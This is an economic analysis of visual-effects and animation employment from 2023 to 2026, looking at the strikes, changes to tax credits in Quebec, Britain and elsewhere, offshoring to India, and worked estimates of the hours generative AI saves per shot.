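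From April to October 2023 the count fell by another 47,700, to 204,100. Two-thirds of that fall had happened by the July count, which came too early to show the actors' strike. The strike began on July 14, and the bureau counts people paid for the period that includes the 12th of the month. The writers' strike alone had stopped a great deal of work, either directly or because producers would not start filming without writers on hand. In November, days after the actors settled, the count rose by 18,400.

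The recovery in production jobs ended in February 2024 at 232,800, about 19,000 below the April 2023 level. Production then lost 36,000 jobs by November 2024 and only 11,600 more by February 2026. Three-quarters of the decline after the strikes therefore came before OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, and losses slowed while video generators were improving fastest. If AI had been the main cause, the decline should have sped up in 2025.

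That argument applies to film crews and producers' own staff, but much less to artists, because the production count leaves out most vendor studios. Artists' jobs also kept falling after the strikes, when orders were low, work was moving abroad and AI tools were improving. The timing alone doesn't show how much of the loss is due to each.

Studios' plans suggest that AI use grew slowly over this period. Executives surveyed by ProdPro in January 2026 planned to use AI tools on an average of 32% of that year's projects, up from 29% a year earlier. These figures include any planned use on a project and don't measure hours saved.

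From 2026 the amount of work ordered may depend partly on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix, with a projected content budget of $20 billion, had made 17 minutes of a documentary in half the time and at half the cost. Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, expected the company to put such savings into more programmes. If it does, the hours per shot will fall while the number of shots rises, and a recovery in the number of series will no longer be evidence that AI did not affect orders.

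## Work moving abroad: tax credits and outsourcing

Effects and animation are among the easiest parts of a film to move because artists can work on the footage anywhere with a fast connection, while the actors and crew must be where the cameras are. The producer can also send the same kind of work on the next film somewhere else. When work moves, the share done locally, $s$, falls in one place and rises in another.

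A 2026 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes how foreign buyers choose where to send work. The large studios and streaming services have departments that work out what each country's tax credits are worth. Producers compare costs after credits, and consider artistic factors only once the budget works. Scenery can bring a drama to France, but effects and animation go wherever the mix of quality, price, tax credit and business relationships is best, and can leave quickly. Much of this evidence comes from French companies that want to keep their own credit, though it fits Mark Russell's account of how productions compare bids.

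### How a credit changes a bid

A vendor quotes its full price, and the producer usually collects the tax credit. If the price is $P$ and the credit refunds a share $c$ of it, the producer's cost after the credit is $P(1-c)$. A vendor in a place with no credit has to quote that lower figure to compete, but a profit margin of 3 to 5 per cent is too small to cover the difference.

Wages also differ between cities. At the American average for the occupation, $112,870 a year, $1 million in wages would pay for about 8.9 years of an artist's work in Los Angeles. The table shows what a producer would pay in each of four cities, first for $1 million of wages and then for the same 8.9 years of work.

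| City | Credit | $1 million of wages, after credit | Average pay | Wages for the same work | Same work, after credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | none | $1,000,000 | $112,900 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| London | 29.25% | $707,500 | $89,800 | $796,000 | $563,000 |
| Montreal | 33% | $670,000 | $71,500 | $634,000 | $425,000 |
| Mumbai | none | $1,000,000 | $15,000 | $133,000 | $133,000 |

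The London and Montreal pay figures are averages for Britain and Quebec from BCTQ's *Mettre en place les bonnes politiques publiques pour favoriser la croissance* (2025), converted at 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar. BCTQ, Quebec's film and television council, promotes the province to foreign producers and lobbies for its studios. The Mumbai wage is a deliberately high assumption for the city. Tripling it would still leave Mumbai cheaper than Montreal.

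Britain's credit is nominally 39%, but companies pay corporation tax on it, according to the government's guide *Claim Audio-Visual Expenditure Credits for Corporation Tax*. At a tax rate of 25%, they keep 29.25%. Montreal's 33% combines Quebec's credit with a federal one. Los Angeles has no credit in the table because a film shot elsewhere can't claim California's credit for its effects alone. A film that California accepts into its programme can claim 35%, which would bring the Los Angeles cost down to $650,000. The table leaves out India's refunds of part of some foreign productions' spending.

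These calculations assume that artists work equally fast everywhere and that vendors charge only for wages. That is more reasonable for rotoscoping than for a creature that a director wants to revise every day. Still, Mumbai costs so much less that it can attract simple work without a tax credit. Cost differences among the expensive cities are small enough that a change in tax rules could redirect work.

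### Quebec cuts its credit

Quebec is the most useful test because the province cut its support for effects work in 2024 for budget reasons unrelated to AI.

Quebec introduced the tax credit in 1998 to attract foreign film shoots, but effects and animation now account for about 85% of its cost, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Chantier de réflexion sur le régime d’aide fiscale à l’industrie audiovisuelle québécoise* (2026). More than 80% of the productions that claim it do no live-action filming in the province. The credit's yearly cost rose from CA$188 million in 2016 to a record CA$477 million in 2022.

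In its March 2024 budget, the government raised the basic rate from 20% to 25%. It also began to count only 65% of the value of an effects or animation contract, with the stated aim of concentrating the aid on wages. A separate 16% bonus for effects stayed in place. Before the change, a producer got back 20% + 16% = 36% of the contract. Since 31 May 2024 the figure has been

$$(25\% + 16\%) \times 65\% = 26.65\%.$$

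On a CA$1 million contract, the refund fell from CA$360,000 to CA$266,500, so the producer's net cost rose by 14.6%. To keep that cost unchanged, a vendor would have had to cut its price by about 13%, several times its likely profit.

Global News reported that some firms expected to lose nearly two-thirds of their revenue the next year. On 28 August 2024, the effects company DNEG announced significant staffing changes. In *Quebec's VFX & Animation Industry Already Experiencing Negative Effects*, the crew union IATSE blamed the new tax credit cap for the changes, but added that the industry had been struggling since the strikes.

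BCTQ's counts, some of them compiled by the accounting firm KPMG, give the sequence:

| Date | Effects and animation jobs in Quebec |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | just over 8,000 |
| December 2023 | 4,663 |
| August 2024 | about 4,000 |
| September 2025 | 2,244 |

The first and third figures come from Cartoon Brew's *Quebec's Animation And VFX Industries Are Collapsing*, which reported a loss of 4,167 jobs in the 20 months from January 2023. The other two come from BCTQ's budget submission for 2026.

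If the counts cover the same studios, Quebec lost about 42% of these jobs before the government announced the change. The strikes and the streaming cutback probably caused this, since Quebec's studios export about 90% of their work. The industry complains that the new rule halved employment, but this leaves out the earlier loss, which was larger in number of jobs.

The losses after August 2024 are much harder to explain without the rule change. Quebec lost another 44% of its jobs in 13 months. Over roughly the same period, the world's effects and animation workforce grew by 1.0%, according to VFX Voice, which used figures from the Visual Effects and Animation World Atlas, a yearly count of the trade. London's workforce fell by 5.1% in the Atlas's 2025 edition, as reported in TVBEurope's *The VFX and Animation World Atlas reveals global industry growth*. A simple difference-in-differences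 comparison, which assumes Quebec would otherwise have lost the same share of jobs as London, attributes about 39 percentage points of Quebec's fall to something particular to Quebec.

The tax credit did not cause all of that. The effects group Technicolor, whose studio MPC had a large operation in Montreal, also collapsed in early 2025. The Quebec and London figures come from different counts.

AI could explain only a small part of the gap, because London's studios could buy the same tools. BCTQ's 2025 submission cites a survey in which 60% of Quebec studios had experimented with AI and thought it could raise productivity by an average of 14% a year. If every studio had achieved that gain from December 2023, with orders unchanged, the hours needed would have fallen by about 20% by September 2025. The number of jobs fell by 52%.

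The studios' estimate of job losses also looks too high. Aviseo, a consultancy that BCTQ hired, calculated in 2024 that the tax credit cut would eliminate 2,967 full-time jobs. Quebec lost 2,419 jobs from all causes between December 2023 and September 2025. Both figures can be right only if the number of jobs would have grown without the cut.

The government's accounts are inconclusive. It projects that the credit cost CA$338 million in 2025, 26% less than in 2023. The lower rate alone would reduce the credit's cost on effects contracts by 26%, even if no work were lost. But the projection may prove wrong, and because the province checks each claim before paying it, the cost appears later than the work.

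BCTQ says that Quebec has dropped from the world's top three effects and animation centres to seventh, and that fewer than 30% of graduates from the relevant courses now find work in their field. In February 2026 the effects company Digital Domain announced that it was closing its Quebec studio, which would eliminate about 100 more jobs. In June 2026 the province began reviewing its film tax credits but left aid for effects and animation out of the review.

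### France and Britain offer more

In 2020 France raised its tax credit for foreign productions from 30% to 40% for those that spend enough on visual effects there. French effects companies nearly doubled their staff between 2020 and 2023, to almost 4,000 full-time posts, according to industry figures in the Assemblée nationale's report. In 2025 half of the fiction projects that used the credit bought effects in France, and 44% of those bought nothing else there.

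Quebec's tax credit cut made France even more attractive. Average pay is about CA$98,000 in Quebec and CA$99,000 in France. After credits, a year of an artist's work in Quebec used to cost 6% less than in France, and now costs about 11% more.

Better tax credit terms did not protect France from the fall in orders. Foreign productions using the credit generated 43,804 jobs of all kinds in 2022 and only 14,756 in 2024. French effects studios were probably taking a larger share of a shrinking market.

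Britain's tax credit covered at most 80% of a film's total core costs, and British companies had long complained that this cap drove effects work abroad, according to the government's *Consultation on additional tax relief for visual effects*. For example, if a film with core costs of £100 million spent £80 million on a British shoot, the shoot alone would use up the cap. Spending the remaining £20 million on effects in London would earn no extra credit, while spending it in Montreal would earn Quebec's credit.

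The government removed the cap for visual effects and raised their tax credit rate from 34% to 39% for spending from 1 January 2025. Relief after tax rises from 20.4% to 29.25%, according to KPMG's *Further relief and other changes for creative industries*. The film in the example gains far more, because relief on its London effects rises from nothing to 29.25%. The government's policy paper *Additional tax relief for visual effects (VFX)* (2024) estimated the cost at £65 million to £75 million a year and predicted no significant macroeconomic impact.

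Some work has moved to London as a result. The first series of Netflix's *Geek Girl* did most of its post-production in Toronto, but the second sent its effects to the London studio Milk VFX. An executive at the production company told Screen Daily that the reasons were "the tax relief and the vast pool of talent in the UK". In a survey of UK Screen Alliance members reported by IBC, 71% had received more sales enquiries since the change.

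The job figures do not yet show whether these enquiries have led to jobs. London's 5.1% fall includes some of the roughly 500 British jobs lost with Technicolor, and some productions had held back work until the new relief began. British buyers were also commissioning less, and Screen Global Production's *UK crew unemployment rose as volume of film and TV releases fell* (2026) reports a 15% drop in scripted commissions. Producers can claim the extra relief only after a film has its final certificate, so the tax authority had received too few claims to publish a figure for 2024–25, according to Animation UK's *Film and TV Production claimed a combined £1.6bn in UK tax reliefs*.

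### British Columbia, California and the Los Angeles share

British Columbia, Quebec's main Canadian rival, raised its credit for foreign productions from 28% to 36% in 2025. Aviseo calculated that the total credit on effects contracts, including the federal part, would rise by less, from 36% to 39%. Quebec's total had been 43% and is now 33%, so Vancouver went from seven percentage points behind Montreal to six ahead.

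Vancouver now ranks fourth in the world for effects and animation, three places above Quebec, but the ranking doesn't show whether it gained jobs. The World Atlas found net growth in only four major markets in the year to mid-2025: India, France, Australia and New Zealand. Canada was not among them, which suggests that any work Vancouver gained from Montreal did not make up for Montreal's losses.

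California made its main change in July 2025, when it raised the yearly budget of its tax credit from $330 million to $750 million, raised the basic rate from 20% to 35%, and opened the credit to animated films and series. Los Angeles County's screen jobs fell 10% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, but that figure is too early to show the effect of the change, because a film that won the credit that summer would probably not have reached its effects vendors by then.

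The state was responding to a steep decline. Los Angeles County's share of American film and television jobs fell from 35% at the start of 2023 to 27% at the end of the year, according to an Otis College study covered in LAist's *LA Is Losing Film And TV Jobs To Other Cities*. Even if the national total had not changed, the county would have lost 23% of these jobs.

Taner Osman, who co-wrote the study, said the jobs had gone to "a little bit of everywhere" rather than to Atlanta or New York in particular. He said the trend began well before the strikes, as other cities offered tax incentives and lower costs. Film and television workers in Los Angeles earn about 60% more than their peers nationally, so other states' tax credits add to an already large saving on wages.

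The 2023 figure is an imperfect measure of effects jobs because it covers all film and television workers, including drivers and editors. The strikes may also have hit scripted production in Los Angeles harder than the reality shows and sports coverage made elsewhere. In addition, the figure compares Los Angeles only with the rest of the United States. An effects job that moved from Burbank to Montreal would lower the county's share only slightly, because the national total would fall too.

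In 2025 Los Angeles still had the largest effects and animation workforce of any city in the World Atlas, with 12,354 people. Mumbai had 10,866 and London 10,564.

Supporters of a national tax credit want to narrow the price gap with other countries. *New Federal Film Tax Credit Proposal Includes Animation* (Lang, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would cover part of a production's American labour costs. Producers could combine the credit with state credits.

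### Animation sent overseas

American television studios were sending animation to Asia decades before visual effects work began moving abroad. The studios usually keep writing, design and storyboarding in Los Angeles and send the animation itself, the most time-consuming stage, overseas.

Lew Morton, executive producer of *Beavis and Butt-Head*, described how the show outsources animation in LAist's *AI is again at the center of Hollywood labor negotiations*. The Los Angeles team sends companies abroad an animatic, a rough version of the episode made from sketches. The companies return a draft, and unionised animators in Los Angeles clean it up. Morton feared that studios would try to save money "by outsourcing more than we already do".

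In autumn 2024, the Animation Guild was negotiating a new contract for about 6,000 workers with the studios' bargaining body. The union wanted limits on subcontracting, and members wanted protection against studios sending more of their work overseas. DreamWorks Animation, based in Glendale, had already told its staff in October 2023 that it would stop making its films entirely in-house and would give part of the work to outside studios.

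The Guild's members ranked replacement by generative AI as a bigger worry than outsourcing. The two threats affect different stages of a show like *Beavis and Butt-Head*. A tool that cleans up rough animation would reduce working hours in Los Angeles, while one that turns an animatic into rough animation would mainly eliminate jobs abroad.

### Rotoscoping in India, and whether AI reaches it first

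Effects vendors send rotoscoping and clean-up to India because these tasks take many hours and need little discussion with the director. An AI tool that speeds them up should therefore reduce the hours of offshore crews first.

A tool that saves eight hours of rotoscoping saves about $434 in wages in Los Angeles, where the average rate is $54 an hour, but only about $58 in Mumbai, at the $7 an hour implied by the table. A Mumbai studio therefore has less reason to pay for the tool.

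A Los Angeles studio, on the other hand, may stop sending the work away. Sending a shot abroad has a roughly fixed cost $F$, for transferring the files securely and checking what comes back. If the task takes $h$ hours, and the hourly wages are $w_L$ in Los Angeles and $w_M$ in Mumbai, outsourcing pays when

$$(w_L - w_M)\,h > F.$$

Suppose $F$, the fixed cost of sending a task to Mumbai, is $60. At these wages, any task longer than about 1.3 hours is cheaper to send there. A 16-hour job costs about $175 in Mumbai and $868 in Los Angeles. If a tool cuts the job to one hour, it costs about $67 in Mumbai and $54 in Los Angeles, so the studio does it in Los Angeles. Mumbai loses 16 hours of work and Los Angeles gains one, so a count of only American jobs would show a small gain from AI.

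Indian studios are already using such tools. Balakrishnan R, who runs the Indian company Basilic Fly Studio, told VFX Voice that AI was "doing a lot of the heavy lifting" in rotoscoping and clean-up, and said this freed artists for creative work. As a studio head speaking to a trade magazine, he had an incentive to describe it that way.

India's workforce grew in the year to mid-2025, so there is no sign of a collapse in headcounts so far. Indian companies have also moved into more demanding work, partly by buying Western vendors. Phantom Digital Effects, based in Chennai, bought two London studios, Milk VFX and Lola Post, in 2025.

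That growth could hide losses among rotoscoping crews. The Atlas tracks 120,000 people at 2,450 studios through company websites and social media profiles, according to UK Screen Alliance's *The VFX and Animation World Atlas reveals global growth* (2025). A laid-off artist may not update a profile for months, and a junior rotoscoper on a short contract may never have had one. Mumbai's total also combines rotoscopers with animators and compositors, so it can't show a shift from one trade to another.

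## What generative AI does to the hours a shot takes

AI rotoscoping may affect crews in Mumbai first, but similar tools now handle crowds, backgrounds and lighting, which studios in richer cities often do themselves. The hours these tools save per shot depend on how long artists spend repairing the output and how often clients allow it on screen. Studios publicise their fastest results but seldom report repair times or how often clients accept the output.

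### Task by task

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 Californians working in effects, animation, post-production, motion graphics and software. In post-production, AI was most reliable at rotoscoping, removing wires, enlarging images, logging footage and changing the length of a piece of music. Anyone can check the results of these tasks, for example by looking to see whether a wire is gone. "Objectively clear tasks are going to be taken over by AI," said one effects worker. There is no such test for a character's walk, which has to suit the story.

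Even the tasks AI does reliably need an artist to finish them. Narayan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology interviewed 15 effects artists with Hollywood blockbuster credits and analysed 26 news articles, all in the first half of 2025. An artist they call Isabelle estimated that AI gets a rotoscoping job about 75% of the way, and that a talented artist can refine the rest. Entry-level artists in the study had noticed much less change. "I look at my day and I'm still rotoing," said one. This may be because only some studios had good tools, or because the tools worked only on easy shots.

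The table combines these interviews with accounts from 2026.

| Stage | What AI does as of late 2026 | What artists still do |
|---|---|---|
| Concept art and previs | Makes many variations in minutes | Choose one and rebuild it for production |
| Animation | At some studios, adds colour and drafts the frames between key poses | Acting, timing and the final look |
| Lighting | Relights footage after the shoot | Match the light to neighbouring shots |
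| Rotoscoping and clean-up | Traces most outlines and removes wires | Check the frames and repair the edges |
| Crowds, backgrounds and establishing shots | Makes footage that is usable after heavy correction | Fix flicker, resolution and details |
| Water | Gives unpredictable results | Most of the work |

AI produces concept art quickly, but the time it saves overall is hard to judge. Casey, another of the Auckland artists, found AI drafts useful for winning approval of an idea, though artists then had to rebuild everything in standard 3D programs, which "created more work downstream". Casey also used AI to decide whether a shot needed a full 3D rebuild or a simpler composite before taking an artist off another task. This saved time that would not show up on any artist's timesheet.

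Computer Graphics World's *Compositing in the Age of AI-Enabled VFX* describes Beeble's SwitchLight, a model that works out the colour and surface properties of objects in ordinary video. An effects artist on the series *Superman & Lois* used it to speed up relighting and to offer compositors effects that would otherwise have been too slow or expensive.

Water remains difficult. Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Netflix's effects studio Eyeline, discussed the problem in Turin in October 2026. Directors often want water that breaks the laws of physics, according to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, an account of the talk on the Russian film site Фильм Про. Eyeline is therefore building controls that let artists set the water's thickness, speed and foam at chosen frames.

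### Why a good-looking image is not enough

Mousavi estimated that generative models can do 60 to 70% of the work. Artists do the remaining 30% or more, including keeping faces steady, reaching the required resolution and giving the director control. This work may well take more than 30% of the time because it contains the hard problems.

Unlike a website illustration, which only has to look right once, a film shot has to match the shots around it and then be revised to satisfy the director's notes.

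Matching faces between shots was a serious problem reported in the Auckland interviews. Ellis, who had tested generative tools for replacing faces, found that the model drew a different version of the character's face from shot to shot. If a model gets the face right in nine shots out of ten, and the errors are independent, it will get all 20 shots in a scene right only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). An artist would have to check all 20 shots and fix two on average.

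Generative tools also make it harder to act on notes. Effects software normally gives the same result from the same inputs. A compositor also keeps the smoke, the actor and the background in separate layers, and can thin the smoke without changing anything else. Generative tools "bake everything together", as Ellis put it, so if the artist asks for thinner smoke, the window behind it may change too.

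In an invented example, an artist needs 40 hours to build a shot in layers and 4 hours to answer each note. A generated version takes 6 hours to make, but each note takes 9 hours because the artist has to generate the shot again and restore everything the director had already approved. After five notes, the generated shot has taken 51 hours and the layered one 60. After ten, the generated shot has taken 96 hours and the layered one 80. AI should save the most time on shots that directors rarely revise, such as a city skyline at the start of a scene.

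File formats were a further obstacle. Remy, an Auckland interviewee, said that the image models she used worked best at 720p, well below cinema resolution, and often needed 8-bit files, which store only 256 levels of each colour. Film studios use a format called EXR, which stores far more, so a colourist can brighten a dark shot without visible bands appearing. Luma AI's Ray3, a video model released in September 2025, has lowered this barrier because it can write EXR files.

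Otis College argues that some correction work is permanent, even with better models, because models learn to produce what is common in their training data and a film needs one particular result. That seems too strong. In the same report, Otis expects correction time to keep falling, and a model has less to fill in when artists supply more of the shot. Eyeline, for instance, films the actor's performance and then changes the location, crowd, lighting or even the camera position around it, instead of generating the shot from a text prompt.

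### What productions have reported

Hogg (2026) wrote in *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX* in January 2026 that AI had not moved beyond affecting conceptual work. But Netflix had already used a generated sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* (2025). Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, called it the first generated final footage in a Netflix original, IBC reported.

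According to TheWrap's *Inside Netflix's Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*, the producers had ten days left and had committed the whole budget elsewhere. Kevin Baillie of Eyeline said traditional effects would have cost about ten times as much, and Sarandos said the work went ten times faster.

Both multiples compare the finished sequence with an estimate for work that nobody did. Without AI, the producers would probably have cut the collapse or filmed something cheaper, so few artists lost any hours to it. Shots like these can lower the average hours per shot without reducing anybody's work. If a series has 1,000 effects shots at 50 hours each, and AI adds ten more at 8 hours each, the average falls from 50 to 49.6 hours while total hours rise by 80.

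The 2026 cases are larger, but several have the same problem. Netflix told shareholders in a July letter that roughly 300 of its titles that year had used generative AI, mostly in post-production. That figure counts a title with one generated crowd the same as a title with a hundred. In the letter, as quoted by IBC, Netflix said the tools gave higher quality more quickly and at lower cost, and that some productions would otherwise have left out key shots.

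One of Netflix's examples was *Brasil 70*, a Brazilian drama about the 1970 World Cup. Its directors wanted to show the actor playing Pelé and then pull out to a packed stadium. "We just want to tilt the camera up," they told Netflix, according to Runway's *Netflix and FutureCel Still Let the Story Be the Why*. Runway sells video generators, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Eyeline built the crowds from filmed people, conventional computer graphics and generated images. Mousavi said that traditional methods would have been very difficult on that budget, which again suggests that these were additional shots rather than cheaper versions of shots vendors would have made anyway.

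The strongest example with a published figure is *The American Experiment*, a documentary series in which Netflix says AI halved the time and cost of producing 17 minutes of footage. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, describes the footage as AI-enhanced and reports that the series has five episodes. If each episode runs an hour, the 17 minutes are less than 6% of the series. Since wages make up most of the cost of effects, artists' hours on those minutes may have fallen by about half. But Netflix did not publish the hours or the price it used for comparison.

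Sarandos had made a looser comparison in 2025, in the articles Narayan and colleagues analysed. He said that *Pedro Páramo* (2024) made its actors look younger for a fraction of what the same effect cost on *The Irishman* (2019), and that the newer film's entire budget roughly equalled the older film's effects bill. The films came out five years apart and had different directors and shots, so the gap can't be put down to AI alone.

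Netflix also bought the toolmaker InterPositive, founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, in March 2026. *Netflix utilise déjà l'IA générative sur près de 300 séries et films* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported in July that the price was $587 million. Affleck's team trained its first model on footage it filmed on a soundstage. Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* lists missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting as the problems the model addresses. In July Sarandos still described the results as "early days".

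The purchase price is weak evidence of large savings, because tools that cut Netflix's $20 billion content budget by only 1% would save $200 million a year and repay the purchase in about three years.

The largest claimed saving in animation comes from Animaj, the studio behind the children's series *Pocoyo*. According to Cartoon Brew's summary of a 2025 Luminate report, the company says its in-house AI cuts production time by 85%, though people still finish the animation. Production time could mean weeks until delivery or hours of work, and it could cover the whole series or only one stage. If the 85% applies only to hours in the animation stage, and that stage takes 40% of all hours, total hours would fall by 34%. Animaj's conditions are also unusually good for AI, because it can train models on simple characters that it controls and doesn't need an outside client's permission.

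None of these figures comes from timing artists on the same shots with and without AI, a comparison that Narayan and colleagues list as future research. The published savings are companies' own claims about productions they chose to discuss.

### The cost of correcting the output

In the Otis College interviews, however, the owner of one effects company said a high-profile television production using AI had "15 artists that are sitting at workstations fixing the AI". Paying all 15, the owner said, "negates any savings".

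The Otis researchers conclude that the studio spent more on supervision than the work would have cost traditionally. The quoted remark supports only the slightly weaker claim that the savings disappeared. It is also anonymous, gives no hours or budget, and comes from someone whose business may compete with the AI work. Still, it describes a supervision cost that no one can check for in the Netflix figures.

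If 15 artists have to correct AI output, the hours saved depend on how long the corrections take. Suppose a vendor had estimated 2,000 hours for a sequence without AI. Fifteen people working 40 hours a week use 600 hours a week. If they finish the corrections in two weeks, the vendor saves 800 hours, or 40%. If they need four weeks, it uses 400 hours more than the estimate. The vendor breaks even if the corrections take about three weeks and two days.

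None of the people Otis interviewed said AI had replaced an entire role. Several said that when AI saved time, supervisors expected more output on tighter schedules for the same pay. In such a workplace, the hours recorded per shot may fall without shortening the artist's week.

### From one task to the whole shot

Three numbers determine how much a tool reduces average hours per shot. Let $a$ be the share of hours spent on tasks that AI can do, $p$ the share of shots on which the client allows it, and $r$ the share of time saved on those tasks after checking and repair. Then

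$$\text{fall in } h = a \times p \times r.$$

Suppose an average shot takes 100 hours, 30 of them on tasks suited to AI. If clients allow AI on half the shots, it affects an average of 15 hours per shot. If it saves 40% of the time on those tasks, the average time per shot falls by 6 hours, or 6%.

The 40% is a net saving. On a ten-hour rotoscoping job, for example, an artist might spend one hour setting up the tool, two checking the frames and three repairing edges, so the job would still take six hours even if the tool traced most of the outline correctly.

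The table changes the numbers one at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Case | Hours in suitable tasks ($a$) | Shots allowed ($p$) | Time saved ($r$) | Change in hours per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 40% | −6% |
| Only rotoscoping and clean-up | 15% | 50% | 40% | −3% |
| Lighting and animation included | 50% | 50% | 40% | −10% |
| Cautious clients | 30% | 20% | 40% | −2.4% |
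| Every client agrees | 30% | 100% | 40% | −12% |
| Heavy repairs | 30% | 50% | 10% | −1.5% |
| Light repairs | 30% | 50% | 75% | −11% |
| Repairs take longer than the old method | 30% | 50% | −20% | +3% |
| All three low | 15% | 20% | 10% | −0.3% |
| All three high | 50% | 100% | 75% | −38% |

A perfect tool that needed no checking would still cut hours by only 15% in the starting case, because most of the work would be outside its reach. Larger cuts require several of the three numbers to improve at once. Doubling any one of them doubles the saving from 6% to 12%, while doubling all three raises it to 48%. A small effect in 2026 therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect a few years later.

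The formula assumes that the shots open to AI take as many hours each as the rest. But clients may first allow AI on simple background shots. If those made up half the shots but only a quarter of the hours, the saving would be 3%. The formula also assumes that clients don't respond to faster work by requesting more versions. If extra versions added 6.4% to the reduced hours, the 6% saving would disappear.

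### How widely studios use AI

The best American survey suggests that fewer than half of film companies use AI. Lang (2026) reported in *View Conference's AI Sales Pitches Were Exhausting* that speakers at the View Conference in Turin in October 2026, including one whose job title was AI evangelist, insisted that everyone already uses it.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. According to figures published by Otis College, 43% of motion picture and sound recording companies said yes, compared with 20% of all American businesses. Using AI for a single email would count, and several production studios told the Otis researchers that they used it mainly for office tasks such as email, billing and dealing with suppliers. The survey also counts companies rather than the hours their artists work, so 43% can't be used as the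 value of $p$.

Use is rising, though. Otis reported that in its letter to shareholders at the start of 2026, Netflix described AI mainly in advertising and merchandising. By July it was writing about the use of AI on 300 titles. Some of the change may be in what Netflix chose to disclose.

Some workers also hide their AI use. A video editor told the Otis researchers about keeping it quiet because "I could be seen as expendable". When artists finish early and don't mention it, their employer's records don't show the hours saved. Interviews and timesheets may both understate what the tools can do.

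### Permission, copyright and union contracts

A vendor doesn't decide alone whether to use generative AI, because the producer owns the film. Netflix's guidelines ask creators to flag early any generated elements that would appear on screen, according to Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025). They also require legal review of generated material that appears in the final work or imitates a performer's likeness, according to Çıtak's *Netflix goes all in on generative AI for filmmaking* (2025). Review adds time to work that the tool was supposed to speed up, so a vendor may find it easier to make a small background fix without generative AI.

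Copyright raises two concerns: the material companies used to train the models, and the ownership of what the models generate. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and a film studio that is suing one AI company will not want its own vendors to use an image that might copy somebody else's work. American copyright also protects only work with a human author, so a studio might be unable to stop others from copying a creature that a model generated on its own.

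Artists also have to keep unreleased footage out of public tools. "No proprietary assets go into public models," Casey told Narayan and colleagues, calling it a hard rule. Some studios avoid public tools by training small models on their own images. CopyCat, a tool in the compositing program Nuke, works this way. An artist finishes a few frames, and the tool learns to repeat the change on the others. Remy ran open-source models locally for similar reasons.

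Eyeline seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2025 Baillie told TheWrap that Eyeline used commercially available video models under business licences and built no generative tools of its own. By October 2026, according to Фильм Про, it relied on its own models and research and avoided ready-made generators. Few vendors could afford this on their thin margins.

Replacing a working production line is also risky. At the Turin conference, Shawn Walsh, an executive at the effects company Cinesite, argued for gradual change and warned against dumping an entire process for something with "an unknown end" (Lang, 2026, *Animation And VFX Leaders Discuss AI And Jobs At View Conference*). A slower method only reduces a vendor's profit, but missing a delivery date can lose it the client.

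Union contracts limit AI less than the public arguments suggest. AI was one of the Animation Guild's main concerns in its 2024 talks with the studios, according to The Ankler's *Strike Summer 2.0*. That December, members ratified a contract that runs until mid-2027. It lets studios use generative AI, but they must tell artists when a job requires it, and artists can ask to discuss alternatives.

Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, notes that the contract of IATSE, the guild's parent union, counts members' use of AI as union work, so a studio cannot move a job out of the union just because the worker now uses AI. The contract does not set how many people a studio must employ. Hannan recommends that IATSE demand minimum staffing in its 2027 negotiations, as the Writers Guild did in 2023. Such a rule would protect jobs even if hours per shot fell.

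The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, reached a new tentative agreement with the studios in May 2026. The agreement's rules matter to effects artists mainly when they make digital copies of performers. Most artists at vendor studios have no union contract, so their employers and clients decide how they use AI.

### The junior jobs most exposed

AI is best at the tasks that beginners do. In visual effects, rotoscoping and clean-up are standard first jobs. In animation, the Cartoon Brew summary lists colouring and in-betweening (drawing the frames between an animator's key poses) as work that AI may automate.

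The same arithmetic gives very different results for junior and senior artists. Suppose a rotoscoper spends 90% of the week on suitable tasks and a compositor 15%. If AI is allowed on half the shots and saves 40% of the time on those tasks, the rotoscoper's hours fall by 18% and the compositor's by 3%. A studio with 10 rotoscopers and 40 compositors would need roughly two fewer rotoscopers and one fewer compositor. It would probably avoid layoffs, because it could let two short contracts lapse and not hire the next two graduates.

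The evidence that this is happening is thin. One editor told Otis College, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," and said they had heard about the great tools available instead. The Otis researchers found that organisations were moving money from people to software, but wrote that junior roles were not yet declining on a large scale. They based that judgement on interviews and did not count hires.

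The entry-level artists in Auckland who were still tracing outlines by hand already had jobs, so their experience is only partly reassuring. The researchers recruited people with experience on Hollywood films, which excluded graduates whom no studio had hired. The interviews also took place before most of the progress described here.

Other signs are hard to attribute to AI. Few graduates of Quebec's effects and animation courses now find work in their field, but the province's studios were shrinking mostly for other reasons. In London, outsourcing to India had eliminated many entry-level jobs before image generators existed.

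Junior posts in animation were also disappearing before generative AI. At an August 2024 rally reported by The Ankler, storyboard artist Nora Meek said studios had used new technology and outsourcing for years to shrink whole departments, including character layout and in-house animation. The remaining artists took on the work for no extra pay. AI may speed up this change.

Compositors' jobs are also becoming broader. Computer Graphics World reports that artists who use AI increasingly take responsibility for a whole shot instead of one small element. That suits experienced people who can recognise a wrong shadow or a drifting edge. Beginners used to learn to spot these errors by fixing them alongside experienced artists. A studio that stops hiring rotoscopers in 2026 may not run short of compositors until several years later, when the people it didn't hire would have been ready for promotion.

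## Freelance demand after image and video generators

Falling demand for artists appears much sooner on freelance platforms such as Upwork than in employment figures, which can take years to show that studios need fewer of them. Clients on these platforms post small jobs that freelancers bid for, so a client who starts making logos with Midjourney can stop posting logo jobs without laying anyone off.

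Researchers can follow freelance demand closely because each job post has a date, a budget and a list of skills. Hui, Reshef and Zhou chose Upwork partly for its speed in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They add in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that a salaried job bundles many tasks, and AI can take over some of them without replacing the employee.

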